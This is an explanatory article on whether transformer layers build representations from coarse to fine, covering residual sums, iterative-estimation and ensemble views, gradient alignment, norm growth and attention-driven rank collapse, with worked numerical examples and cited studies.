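# Do transformers build representations from coarse to fine across their layers?

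## How transformer layers work and what "coarse to fine" claims

A transformer is a type of neural network that turns text, images or other data into a sequence of vectors and passes the sequence through a stack of layers with the same design. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and it now underlies nearly all large language models and many vision systems. Each layer computes a vector for every position in the sequence and adds it to the earlier layers' output at that position. People often describe this process as "coarse to fine", meaning that the first layers form a rough representation of the input and later layers refine it. They often say that the addition step, called a residual connection, makes this gradual refinement possible.

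Researchers use "coarse" to mean at least four different things, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of what a layer does.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table then gives each token a vector, called its embedding. The vector that represents a token at a given depth in the model is called its hidden state. This vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in the largest, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Vision transformers take a sequence of image patches in place of words, as in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020).

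Each layer, or block, has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens. A feed-forward network, usually called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), then processes each token by itself. In the usual modern arrangement, pre-norm, each part works on a rescaled copy of the hidden state and adds its result to the original. Write $h_{l-1}$ for the hidden state that enters block $l$. With slightly different numbering, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, give the block as four steps:

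$$a_l = \text{Attention}_l(\text{Norm}(h_{l-1}))$$

$$h'_l = h_{l-1} + a_l$$

$$m_l = \text{MLP}_l(\text{Norm}(h'_l))$$

$$h_l = h'_l + m_l$$

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) includes the example text "The Statue of Liberty is located in". We can follow its last token, "in", through one block.

The layer first normalises the vector to a standard scale, so that the attention part receives numbers of a predictable size however large the hidden state has become. This leaves the original $h_{l-1}$ unchanged.

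Attention consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head has its own learned matrices, which produce three short vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query of "in" with the keys of all the tokens up to and including "in", converts the match scores into weights that sum to one, and uses these weights to average the values. If a head puts most of its weight on "Liberty", the average mostly carries information from that position. A last matrix maps the average back to the full length of the hidden state. Vaswani and colleagues described this step as stacking the results of all heads and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that the same calculation splits into one term per head, so $a_l$ is the sum of the heads' separate contributions.

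The block then adds $a_l$ to the hidden state, normalises a copy of the sum and passes that copy to the MLP. The MLP expands the vector, typically to four times its length, applies a nonlinear function to each entry and maps the result back to the original length. It processes each token separately, though the hidden state of "in" may already contain information that attention brought from "Statue" or "Liberty".

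After the last block $L$, the model normalises $h_L$ once more and multiplies it by an output matrix, which gives one score for each word in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Here a good model gives a high probability to "New", the start of "New York City". An image classifier ends similarly, with scores for object classes instead of words.

### The residual sum

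The vector that a block adds is its update:

$$u_l = a_l + m_l = h_l - h_{l-1}$$

So $h_1 = h_0 + u_1$, where $h_0$ is the embedding, and $h_2 = h_0 + u_1 + u_2$. Carrying on to the last block gives

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} u_l$$

The final hidden state is the embedding plus every update. Because $u_l$ is defined as a difference, this holds for any weights, including the random ones a model starts with before training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the sum under the heading of iterative refinement, and it does look like a first draft followed by a series of edits, but the equation doesn't require early updates to be rough or late ones to be precise. Each update also depends on the earlier ones, because each block computes $u_l$ from $h_{l-1}$, which contains them.

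Whether the hidden state is a plain sum depends on where normalisation is applied. The original transformer was post-norm, so each part normalised the hidden state after the addition. This rescaled everything accumulated so far, and the hidden state was no longer a plain sum. Pre-norm is now standard because it makes training more stable, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes. A newer variant, which *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) calls Peri-LN, also normalises each part's result just before adding it. This does not rescale the hidden state itself, so the plain sum still holds.

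Papers use the word "output" for both $h_l$ and $u_l$, which causes confusion. When Elhage and colleagues describe the running hidden state as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all previous layers, "output" means the update. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) use a block's "output" to mean the state after the addition, including everything carried over from earlier blocks. Here, "block output" means $h_l$ and "update" means $u_l$.

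A block can add entirely new information while barely changing the direction of the hidden state. For example, if the hidden state is (10, 0) and the update is (0, 1), the new block output is (10, 1). Its cosine similarity with the old output is about 0.995, so someone comparing block outputs would conclude that the block did almost nothing. But the update is at right angles to the hidden state, so it is entirely new information. Its relative size, meaning its length divided by the length of the hidden state, is 0.1. For this reason, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, study block outputs and updates separately. They measure similarity between block outputs because later computation works from these accumulated states, and they warn that this does not reveal what each layer computes.

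### Where the idea came from

Residual connections began as a fix for a training problem. *Highway Networks* (Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber, 2015) proposed layers with learned gates that mix a new value with a copy of the old one, so that information could pass through many layers. Later that year, *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) dropped the gates. It reported that adding layers to an ordinary image network could make it worse even on its own training data. On the ImageNet benchmark, a plain 34-layer network had a validation error of 28.54%, against 27.94% for an 18-layer one. This is odd, since the deeper network could in principle copy the shallower one and have its extra layers pass their input through unchanged.

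To address this, He and colleagues let a group of layers compute $F(x)$ and pass on $F(x) + x$. The group can then leave its input unchanged if training pushes $F$ towards zero, which they supposed would be easier than learning to copy the input. With this change, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%, below the 27.88% of its 18-layer counterpart. They also reported that the trained $F$ generally gave small responses. They mentioned coarse and fine scales only in passing, when comparing their method with multigrid solvers, which solve an equation on a coarse grid and then work out corrections on finer ones. Their argument was about optimisation, and they did not claim that a trained network works from coarse to fine.

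That claim came a year later, from Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*. The usual picture of deep learning at the time was that each layer computes a new and more abstract set of features. Experiments had begun to contradict it: removing almost any single layer from a trained residual network did little harm, which should be impossible if every layer depends on a fresh representation from the one below. Greff and colleagues proposed that a group of consecutive blocks works on a single set of features. The first block gives a rough estimate of them, and the following blocks improve the estimate without changing what the features stand for. If $A_i$ is the value that feature $i$ is heading for and $a_i^k$ is its value after block $k$, their condition is

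$$\mathbb{E}[a_i^k - A_i] = 0$$

Every block's estimate is right on average and differs from the target only by scatter, so the average update within the group must be zero. In a test of this on a 50-layer residual network with 5,000 images, the average error stayed near zero and the scatter shrank from block to block in the first three of the network's four groups, but the last group's estimates were too low on average.

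Greff and colleagues studied image networks divided into stages, with the size of the representation changing between stages. They proposed that the layers within a stage refine one representation, and that the move to a new level of abstraction happens between stages. A standard transformer keeps its hidden states the same size from the first block to the last, so nothing in its structure marks where one level would end and the next begin. Applying the theory to transformers therefore requires further assumptions.

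Veit and colleagues explained the same removal experiments differently. Expanding two residual blocks gives

$$h_2 = h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2(h_0 + f_1(h_0))$$

and they read this as a bundle of routes through the network, since data can enter or skip each block. With $n$ blocks there are $2^n$ routes. Deleting one block disables half of them and leaves the other half working. In their tests on small images, deleting a single block from a 110-layer residual network usually made no noticeable difference, whereas deleting any layer from a conventional 15-layer network reduced it to chance. They concluded that a residual network behaves like an ensemble, a collection of models whose results combine. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (2017) describes the ensemble view and the iterative-estimation view as two schools of thought about the same architecture.

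Elhage and colleagues brought the additive picture to transformers and popularised the term residual stream for the running hidden state. They describe it as a communication channel that blocks read from and write to, where different blocks can use different directions in the space without disturbing each other. What a block writes stays there unless a later block removes it. They saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons remove information by writing the negative of what they read. Such a channel could carry successive refinements of one estimate, but it could equally carry intermediate results from one block to a much later one.

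### Four meanings of "coarse"

Newton's method for square roots is a clear example of coarse-to-fine computation, and it has the residual form, since each step adds an update to the current estimate. To find the square root of 2, it starts with $x = 1$ and repeatedly adds $(2/x - x)/2$ to $x$, which gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. The first value is a usable rough answer, and each step brings it closer, with updates that shrink in size from 0.5 to about 0.08 to about 0.002.

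Applied to transformers, "coarse to fine" means that early blocks output a coarse version of a representation, and later blocks add detail while mostly keeping what was there. *Tuning Language Models by Mixture-of-Depths Ensemble* (2024) makes a weak claim about the cause, that residual connections "allow hidden representations to evolve gradually". The stronger claim, that training pushes residual blocks towards refinement, needs a separate derivation.

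"Coarse" is unambiguous in Newton's method because the estimate is a single number. A hidden state has thousands of numbers that encode many things at once, so the word can mean any of the following.

| Meaning of "coarse" | What the claim predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A rough guess at the output | Predictions decoded from successive hidden states come closer to the final one | No usable prediction until a single late block produces it |
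| A general category | "Bird" becomes readable at a shallower depth than "sparrow" | The specific label appears first, or both appear together |
| Global structure | The layout of a scene or the topic of a text comes before edges or links between adjacent words | Local detail comes first |
| A large change | Relative update size falls from block to block | Updates stay level, or grow again near the end |

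Gupta and colleagues use the rough-guess sense of "coarse" when they describe language models as following a "guess-then-refine" pattern, in which the early prediction tends to be a very common word. *Free-Grained Hierarchical Visual Recognition* (2025) uses the general-category sense. It trains a vision transformer on bird images to predict the order at layer 8, the family at layer 10 and the species at layer 12, which worked better than starting at layer 6 or at layer 10. This is evidence that a network can use a coarse-to-fine sequence when its designers impose one, but it doesn't show that networks adopt one unprompted.

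Testing for general categories can also mislead. The bird dataset has 13 orders and 200 species, so a noisy hidden state will indicate the right order far more often than the right species. Even if later blocks only reduced noise, the order would become readable before the species. A researcher could mistake this for a hierarchy of concepts when only the first meaning of "coarse to fine" applies.

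Coarse-to-fine order across layers can also be confused with coarse-to-fine order during training. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) argues that language models learn broad distinctions, such as verb versus non-verb, earlier in training than finer ones such as tense. A fully trained model could still compute both distinctions in the same block.

The sentence about the Statue of Liberty shows how the meanings differ. Suppose an early hidden state of "in" yields the prediction "the", and the final one yields "New". This is plausible because "the" very often follows "in", and Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer with no blocks can only predict from the current token, so the best it can do is learn which word tends to follow which. The change from "the" to "New" fits the first meaning, in which an early guess is later corrected. It does not fit the second,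 because "the" is not a broader category that contains "New York". That would need something like "a place", then "an American city", then "New York". The order is also the reverse of what the third meaning predicts, because the early guess uses local information from the neighbouring word, and global information from the rest of the sentence arrives only afterwards.

The size of an update doesn't determine whether the prediction changes. If "the" scores 5.0 and "New" scores 4.9, a tiny update can swap them, while a large one can leave the ranking alone if it writes in directions that the output matrix ignores. The depth at which a prediction settles also varies widely from token to token. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that in an answer by the model GPT-OSS-120B, words such as "and" and "is" often settled at fairly shallow layers, while the symbols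 of the answer itself settled only in deep ones. A settled prediction doesn't show whether the hidden state has stopped changing.

Given a photograph of a sparrow on a fence with hills behind it, a vision transformer might first encode the edges of the fence and the texture of the feathers, then how far away things are, then "bird", and finally "sparrow". The last two steps go from general to specific, but the first two go from local to global, which is fine to coarse on the third meaning. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) offers some evidence for the local-to-global steps. It trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of a 12-layer vision transformer, and they detected object boundaries best at layer 5 and estimated the distance of surfaces best at layer 8. However, *Beyond Compression* (2026), summarising earlier research, reports that vision transformers take in global information at early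 layers while residual connections help to preserve local detail. These findings need not conflict, since a block can gather information from the whole image well before a simple classifier can recover the scene's layout from the hidden states.

Transformers may not always represent a general category, such as "bird", before a specific one, such as "sparrow". *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) examined two models that process images together with text. Scene information was present in the image tokens at nearly every layer, but the broader, superordinate category emerged later in one model and only in the last few layers of the other. The method reads hidden states through the model's vocabulary, so it could miss a category encoded in another form.

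The term "coarse to fine" is also used loosely. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) found that colours and textures peak in the early layers of a vision transformer and objects and activities in the late ones, and calls this the canonical coarse-to-fine order. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) reports a similar progression, with neurons that respond mainly to simple images early and to complex ones later. But combining simple features into complex ones is a different process from refining a rough estimate, since a texture is a component of a bird's appearance rather than a rough version of the bird.

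### Three accounts of what depth does

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) sets out three accounts of how a network might use many layers, each with its own predictions.

In the traditional view, called composition, blocks build complex features from simpler ones. For example, edges make shapes and shapes make objects, while in language, syntax supports meaning and meaning supports reasoning. Liu and colleagues draw two predictions from this view. First, the hidden states of simple inputs should stop changing partway through the network, while those of harder inputs keep changing. Second, a deep network should resemble a shallow one at the same layer number, because both need the same elementary features first and the deep network's extra layers add higher-level ones.

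On the second account, the hidden state moves along a smooth path and each block takes one small step. The idea comes from the numerical solution of differential equations, and *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) traces its use for deep networks to work from 2017 and 2018. If depth plays the role of time, running from 0 to 1, a network with $L$ blocks computes

$$h(t + 1/L) = h(t) + \tfrac{1}{L}\, g(h(t), t)$$

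A deeper network follows the same path in more steps, so each update should be smaller. Neighbouring updates should also point in nearly the same direction, as short adjacent pieces of a smooth curve do.

The third account, averaging, comes from the ensemble view. Many blocks do roughly the same job, each with its own error, and the errors partly cancel in the sum. Suppose every block adds $1/L$ times the sum of the right answer and an independent error of variance $\sigma^2$. After $k$ blocks, the running sum points towards the right answer with a relative error variance of $\sigma^2/k$. The prediction improves steadily with depth, as the rough-guess meaning of "coarse to fine" requires, but no block specialises in detail, and shuffling the blocks would not change the final sum. Updates also get smaller in deeper networks under this account, but neighbouring updates need not point in the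 same direction, since each carries its own error. Liu and colleagues' own tests favour this account for most of the middle layers of language models.

Smooth steps and averaging are both forms of refinement, so evidence that predictions improve gradually cannot distinguish between them. Shrinkage in deeper networks doesn't bear directly on the fourth meaning of "coarse", large changes before small ones, because it is a comparison between models of different depth rather than between early and late blocks within one model. Composition can also look coarse to fine, for instance if a late block combines "bird" and "short thick beak", two results that earlier blocks stored, into "sparrow".

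The practical question, as Csordás and colleagues put it, is whether models use depth to compose features into computations that a shallow model could not perform, or only spread the same computation over more layers. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, offer a precise test for part of it. Let $g_i(h)$ and $g_j(h)$ be the updates that two blocks produce from a hidden state $h$, with block $i$ coming first. Define

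$$\delta_{ij}(h) = g_j(h + g_i(h)) - g_j(h)$$

$\delta_{ij}$ is the difference between what block $j$ adds after block $i$ has acted and what it would have added without block $i$. The two blocks make independent edits when $\delta_{ij}$ is zero; otherwise, block $j$'s computation depends on block $i$'s result.

A large $\delta_{ij}$ rules out independent edits but is compatible with refinement. In Newton's method, the first step from 1 adds 0.5, and the second, from 1.5, subtracts about 0.083. Without the first step, the second would have started from 1 and added 0.5. The difference is about 0.583, seven times the size of the second step's actual update. Successive corrections to one estimate can depend strongly on each other because each corrects the error left by the previous one.

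## What residual addition and attention heads allow in theory

Newton's method refines its estimate because its formula directs every step toward the answer. A transformer block has no such formula, so if blocks refine a prediction, training must have shaped their weights to do so. The theoretical question is whether adding updates to a running hidden state makes training likely to produce such weights.

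### The gradient argument

The main argument that residual addition encourages coarse-to-fine processing comes from *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, by Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues. Here, "coarse" means a rough guess at the output.

Training reduces a number called the loss. For a language model, this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the loss that would result if the output layer read the hidden state $h$ at once, skipping all remaining blocks. The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}(h)$ points in the direction in which a small change to $h$ raises this loss fastest. For a small update $u_l$, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

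$$\mathcal{L}(h_{l-1} + u_l) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_{l-1}) + u_l \cdot \nabla\mathcal{L}(h_{l-1})$$

with an error that grows with the square of the update's length. Applying this to every block in turn gives

$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_0) + \sum_{l=1}^{L} u_l \cdot \nabla\mathcal{L}(h_{l-1})$$

The left side is the model's actual loss. Training lowers it, and one way to do so is to make the products on the right negative, which means that the updates point toward lower loss.

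Suppose a model is predicting the word after "The Statue of Liberty is located in", and its vocabulary has only two words, "the" with a score of 5.0 and "New" with 4.9. The loss on "New" is 0.744. An update that raises the score of "New" by 0.2 lowers the loss by 0.100, close to the 0.105 the formula gives. An update that raises the score by 4 lowers the loss by 0.724, but the formula gives 2.1, which is impossible because the loss can't fall below zero. The argument therefore works only if the updates are small, as Jastrzębski and colleagues acknowledged.

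Even with small updates, the argument has two weaknesses. Training only optimizes the loss after all the updates are summed, so a model whose loss goes from 4 to 2 to 1 over two blocks does no better than one whose loss goes from 4 to 5 to 1. Requiring each update to point downhill is also a loose condition, since half of all possible directions have a negative dot product with the gradient.

Later blocks also use the hidden state differently from the output layer. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) defines the loss-to-go as the final loss after the hidden states have passed through all the remaining layers. Along the model's own path, the loss-to-go is the same at every depth, because the remaining layers always lead to the same output. A block can therefore make an immediate readout worse while producing what a later block needs.

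### Tests in image networks and transformers

Jastrzębski and colleagues tested the argument on four residual networks that classified small images. They measured the cosine between each block's update and the loss gradient. The average cosine was negative for every block and more negative in later blocks, reaching about −0.1 in the last block of a 110-layer network.

One of the four networks kept its hidden states the same size throughout its ten blocks, as a transformer does. Its first few blocks changed the representation heavily, with updates up to twice as long as the hidden state, and removing these blocks sharply reduced accuracy. Later blocks made much smaller changes. The researchers concluded that early blocks mainly build new representations and later ones refine them. The small-update formula doesn't hold for those early blocks, so their negative cosines are weak evidence that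 they lowered the loss.

They also found that the late blocks mostly affected borderline images, where a change of less than 10% in probability would flip the answer. When they ran the last block of the 110-layer network 20 extra times, scaling down its updates to keep the hidden state from exploding, accuracy on about 51 borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, although the overall test loss got worse. A block that improves accuracy when repeated behaves like an iterative procedure, at least near the decision boundary. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) similarly repeats a range of layers in language models without retraining, and reports results consistent with refinement.

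If late blocks all performed the same refinement step, they could also share one set of weights. Sharing the weights without any other change made the image network worse. A 110-layer network with shared weights and separate normalisation for each repetition had a test error of 6.62%, slightly better than the 6.99% of a 38-layer network with about as many parameters. The ordinary 110-layer network, with three times the parameters, reached 6.13%, so one repeated block could not fully replace its separate blocks.

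The closest replication in a transformer is in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), which measured the same cosine in Pythia 6.9B, an open language model, over about 16 million tokens. In every layer, the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time. Its magnitude never exceeded 0.05, but chance would give much smaller values. For random vectors with the same 8.4 million dimensions (4,096 for each of 2,048 tokens), the 5th percentile was −0.0006. The alignment is therefore real but slight. Even at −0.05, the downhill part accounts for only 0.25% of the update's squared length. The gradient argument doesn't explain the purpose of the other 99.75%, which has no first-order effect on the loss.

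*Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (Brothers, Tien and colleagues, 2024) measured the loss directly, instead of using the approximation, after each of the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL as the model completed 330 English idioms. The median update lowered the loss on the true last word at nearly every layer, even for idioms that the model got wrong. This directly supports gradual improvement, but only in one older model on a narrow task, and a median can hide idioms for which the loss rises and then falls.

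Another test is whether each update points towards the final hidden state. Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that it does in LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. They tested this on ten maths problems and took the result as evidence of refinement. But the path from $h_{l-1}$ to $h_L$ is the sum of the remaining updates, including $u_l$. If $k$ updates remain, all equally long and at right angles to each other, the cosine between the next one and the remaining path is $1/\sqrt{k}$. In a 32-layer model, this rises from 0.18 at the first block to 1 at the last without any refinement, so only alignment above that level would count as evidence.

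### Norm growth and the limit on rotation

Addition also affects the length, or norm, of the hidden state, and so bears on "coarse" in the sense of large changes before small ones. The squared length after an update is

$$\|h + u\|^2 = \|h\|^2 + 2\,h \cdot u + \|u\|^2$$

An update at right angles to the hidden state makes the middle term zero, so the length still grows. The length shrinks only if the update points backwards strongly enough to outweigh $\|u\|^2$. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) argues that this is unlikely to happen consistently in a high-dimensional space, so the hidden state tends to get longer with depth. In the paper's experiments, standard models reached norms up to 120 times those of a design that controls the growth.

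A long hidden state is hard to turn. Picture $h$ as an arrow and $u$ as a shorter arrow attached to its tip. The end of $u$ can lie anywhere on a sphere around that tip, and the largest turn comes when the line from the origin just touches the sphere. If $r = \|u\|/\|h\|$ is the relative update size, with $r$ below 1, the largest possible angle satisfies

$$\sin\theta_{\max} = r$$

An update one tenth as long as the hidden state can turn it by at most about 5.7 degrees, so the cosine similarity between the old and new states is at least about 0.995, whatever the block computes.

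Suppose the embedding and every update have length 1, and each update is at right angles to the hidden state it joins. Just before block $l$, the hidden state has length $\sqrt{l}$, so the relative update size is $1/\sqrt{l}$. Block 1 turns the hidden state by 45 degrees, and block 100 turns it by 5.7 degrees. Later blocks turn the hidden state less even though every update has the same length and none corrects another. Researchers have measured shrinking relative updates in trained models, but this shrinkage is not enough to show refinement.

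A block could compensate by writing longer updates, but pre-norm makes this difficult because each part of the block receives a rescaled copy of the hidden state, which keeps its direction but not its length. Figliolia and Millidge point out that a block can match its updates to the usual length at its depth, but can't adjust them for a token whose hidden state is unusually long. Weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, also discourages longer updates because they require larger weights. Figliolia and Millidge accept that small late updates may partly reflect useful refinement, but argue that the architecture may be wasting the capacity of deep layers.

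The part of an update that lies along the hidden state doesn't turn it at all. He, Zhang and Yan (2026), in *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition*, separate the two effects by writing the new state as

$$h + u = (1 + \alpha)h + u_\perp, \qquad \alpha = \frac{u \cdot h}{\|h\|^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ rescales the hidden state and $u_\perp$ rotates it. A small rotation can account for most of a block's contribution. In the language model Qwen3-1.7B, removing the perpendicular parts of the MLP updates raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by millions of points, while removing the parallel parts did far less damage.

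### Layers as steps of a differential equation

The smooth-path account of depth makes stronger assumptions. The curve that its steps of length $1/L$ follow is the solution of a differential equation:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = g(h, t)$$

Any residual network can be written in this form by setting $g$ equal to $L$ times each update. The form is informative only if updates shrink roughly as $1/L$ as the network gets deeper, and if $g$ changes smoothly between consecutive blocks and between nearby hidden states. Theoretical work usually assumes this smoothness. For instance, *A First-Order Mean Field Control Analysis of Transformer Layers under Cross-Entropy Training* (2026) derives one of its results for functions that are twice continuously differentiable in both the states and the parameters.

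The equation $dh/dt = h$ is an example that meets these conditions. Starting from 1, the exact value at $t = 1$ is about 2.718. One step gives 2, two steps give 2.25, ten give 2.594 and a hundred give 2.705. Extra depth makes the final value more accurate, but each step is slightly longer than the one before and remains a constant fraction of $h$, so the steps don't go from coarse to fine.

Trained networks partly meet the conditions. *Residual Alignment* (2024) examined the Jacobians of the updates in image networks, the matrices that describe how an update responds to small changes in its input. Their largest singular values, which measure the strongest responses, fell in inverse proportion to depth, and the corresponding directions lined up across blocks. Small steps along one smooth path would produce roughly this pattern. *Transformer Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) found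 a similar alignment in 38 language models, whose hidden states moved along nearly straight paths with exponentially growing gaps between layers. It does not list inverse scaling with depth among its findings.

*Transformer Dynamics* (2025) reports that successive layers in Llama 3.1 8B are highly correlated but that the dynamics change with depth. A differential equation can model this change through its dependence on $t$ if the change is gradual. However, an ordinary block can make two different sequences of hidden states identical in one step by subtracting the part in which they differ. A smooth differential equation can't model such a block because its separate paths never merge.

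### Attention as a sum over heads

The attention part of an update is the sum of its heads' contributions. Written out for token $t$, it is

$$a_t = \sum_{i=1}^{H} W_O^{(i)} \sum_{s \le t} A_{ts}^{(i)}\, W_V^{(i)}\, \text{Norm}(h_s)$$

For head $i$, $A_{ts}^{(i)}$ is the attention weight from token $t$ to token $s$, $W_V^{(i)}$ is the matrix that produces the values, and $W_O^{(i)}$ maps their weighted average back to full length.

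GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, has 768-dimensional hidden states and 12 attention heads per block. Each head's output is computed from a value vector of 64 numbers, so it lies in a subspace of at most 64 dimensions. The 12 subspaces in a block could divide the hidden space without overlapping, since 12 × 64 = 768, but the architecture doesn't require this. Two heads in a block can write in the same directions and reinforce or cancel each other. Across all 12 blocks there are 144 heads, which would need 9,216 dimensions to avoid overlapping if each used its full 64, so some would have to overlap. The MLPs also write into the same 768 dimensions.

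Because attention is divided into heads, one block can do several things at once. One head could add information about a text's topic while another copies a detail from the previous word, both at the same depth. The architecture doesn't order heads from coarse to fine, either within a block or across blocks.

Plain addition also gives every contribution the same weight, which can hide detail. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes a method that rescales the contributions along their main directions before adding them. The method reached 0.86 accuracy on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, compared with 0.75 for a linear adjustment of the final output alone. Individual heads evidently held useful distinctions that were hard to recover from the sum.

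### Why averaging makes tokens alike

Each head computes a weighted average, and averaging shrinks differences. Suppose two tokens have the values 0 and 1, and each puts a weight of 0.7 on itself and 0.3 on the other. One round of averaging gives 0.3 and 0.7, so the gap falls from 1 to 0.4. After ten rounds it is about 0.0001. Softmax gives some weight to every token a head can see, even irrelevant ones. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) observes that repeated mixing of this kind can only bring representations closer together.

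If "coarse" means global structure, attention on its own moves from fine to coarse, which complicates the coarse-to-fine claim. Each token starts with its own embedding, which is local and specific. Repeated averaging by attention then replaces the differences between tokens with what the whole sequence has in common.

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved how quickly this can happen in a network made only of attention layers. Let $D(X)$ be the distance between a set of hidden states $X$ and the nearest set in which all tokens are identical. After $L$ layers,

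$$D(X^L) \le c^{(n-1)/2}\, D(X)^n, \qquad n = 3^L, \quad c = 4H\beta / \sqrt{d_{qk}}$$

where $\beta$ limits the size of the weights, $H$ is the number of heads and $d_{qk}$ is the length of the queries and keys. If $c$ equals 1 and the distance starts at 0.5, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, about 0.002 after two and less than a hundred-millionth after three. The fall is faster than in the two-token example because the attention weights there were fixed. In a real attention layer, similar tokens have similar queries and therefore choose similar weights, which makes their averages even more alike. The end state is called rank collapse, since a matrix whose rows are all identical has rank one.

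The theorem guarantees collapse only for small weights and for tokens that start out fairly similar, but Dong and colleagues observed it more widely. When they removed the residual connections from the language models BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, the tokens in all three rapidly became alike. Keeping the MLPs didn't prevent this, although Dong and colleagues caution that the MLPs were receiving inputs unlike any from their training.

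### What the residual path preserves

A residual connection adds each average to the token's old value instead of replacing that value. In the two-token example, 0 and 1 become 0.3 and 1.7. The gap grows from 1 to 1.4, but the mean doubles from 0.5 to 1, so the gap relative to the mean falls from 2 to 1.4. After ten such layers, this ratio is only about 0.06, because the gap keeps growing but the part that the tokens share grows faster.

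This explains why theorists seem to disagree about whether residual connections prevent collapse. Dong and colleagues showed that infinitely many settings of the weights preserve the differences at any depth, but their simplest example switches attention off. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) describes more precisely what prevents exact rank loss, and also cites work on conditions in which residual connections alone fail. In *Why "Classic" Transformers Are Shallow and A Depth-Enabling Technique*, Yu and Zhang (2026) measure similarity instead of exact rank. They prove that in post-norm transformers with random starting weights, similarity tends to rise with depth despite the residual path. An earlier version of the paper reports that similarity approached its maximum in untrained 100-layer BERT and ALBERT models.

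The residual strength a transformer needs depends on its depth. *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) calculates the minimum at the start of training, and 60-layer models that began in the collapsed range failed to learn. The paper also identifies an opposite failure, in which large initial query and key weights lock attention onto a few arbitrary tokens. *Lambda-Skip Connections* gives a sufficient condition for an adjustable residual strength to prevent collapse. *Mind the Gap* shows that collapse within a layer gets worse as the text gets longer.

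Papers disagree about whether normalisation affects collapse. Dong and colleagues concluded that it doesn't. *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026) says a later result by Wu and colleagues refutes this, because attention with normalisation can settle at any rank. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* interprets the later work differently, saying that normalisation's protection against collapse doesn't extend to self-attention.

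In pre-norm models, the growth in the hidden state's norm that weakens late blocks also helps keep tokens distinct. As the hidden state gets longer, each new attention average makes up a smaller share of it and mixes the tokens less. Yu and Zhang count pre-norm among the methods that avoid excessive similarity between tokens by reducing the role of attention.

Direct evidence from trained networks is limited. *Force without transmission* (2026) caused rank collapse in networks of 9 to 11 million parameters by weakening their residual connections. Stronger weight decay and larger initial weights did not cause it when the connections were intact. Restoring the connections brought back the rank, but the loss didn't return to the level of a healthy network.

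Attention can also sharpen differences, because the value and output matrices can reverse the sign of an average. Subtracting half of each token's average, instead of adding it, turns 0 and 1 into −0.15 and 0.65 and raises the gap relative to the mean from 2 to 3.2. MLPs can also separate tokens by applying a nonlinear function to each one. Whether a real block blurs or sharpens differences depends on its weights.

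Residual connections also create short routes through the network. A model with 6 layers of 2 heads has 729 routes if each route can go through either head or bypass both at every layer, and 12 of these pass through exactly one head. Dong and colleagues trained small transformers on three tasks and tested routes of each length. Routes through one head reached accuracies above 0.8 in memorising labels, 0.6 in sorting letters and 0.65 in finding the outer points of a set, while long routes did little better than guessing. This favours the ensemble view over composition through many layers, though only for small models on simple tasks.

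### Erasing and writing something unrelated

Residual addition lets a block refine its input but doesn't force it to. A block can replace $h$ with an entirely different vector $G(h)$ by adding the update $u = G(h) - h$. The residual form does make small changes easy, which biases the network towards gradual change, and *Residual Connections Harm Generative Representation Learning* (2026) suggests that having to learn increments may influence what kind of procedure a network learns.

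A block can erase part of a hidden state by adding the negative of that part. For example, adding the update $u = (0, -4)$ to $h = (3, 4)$ gives $(3, 0)$. Pre-norm makes such erasure imprecise. A block that reads only the direction of the hidden state receives the same input from $(3, 4)$ and $(6, 8)$, so it writes the same update to both, and $(6, 8)$ becomes $(6, 4)$ instead of $(6, 0)$.

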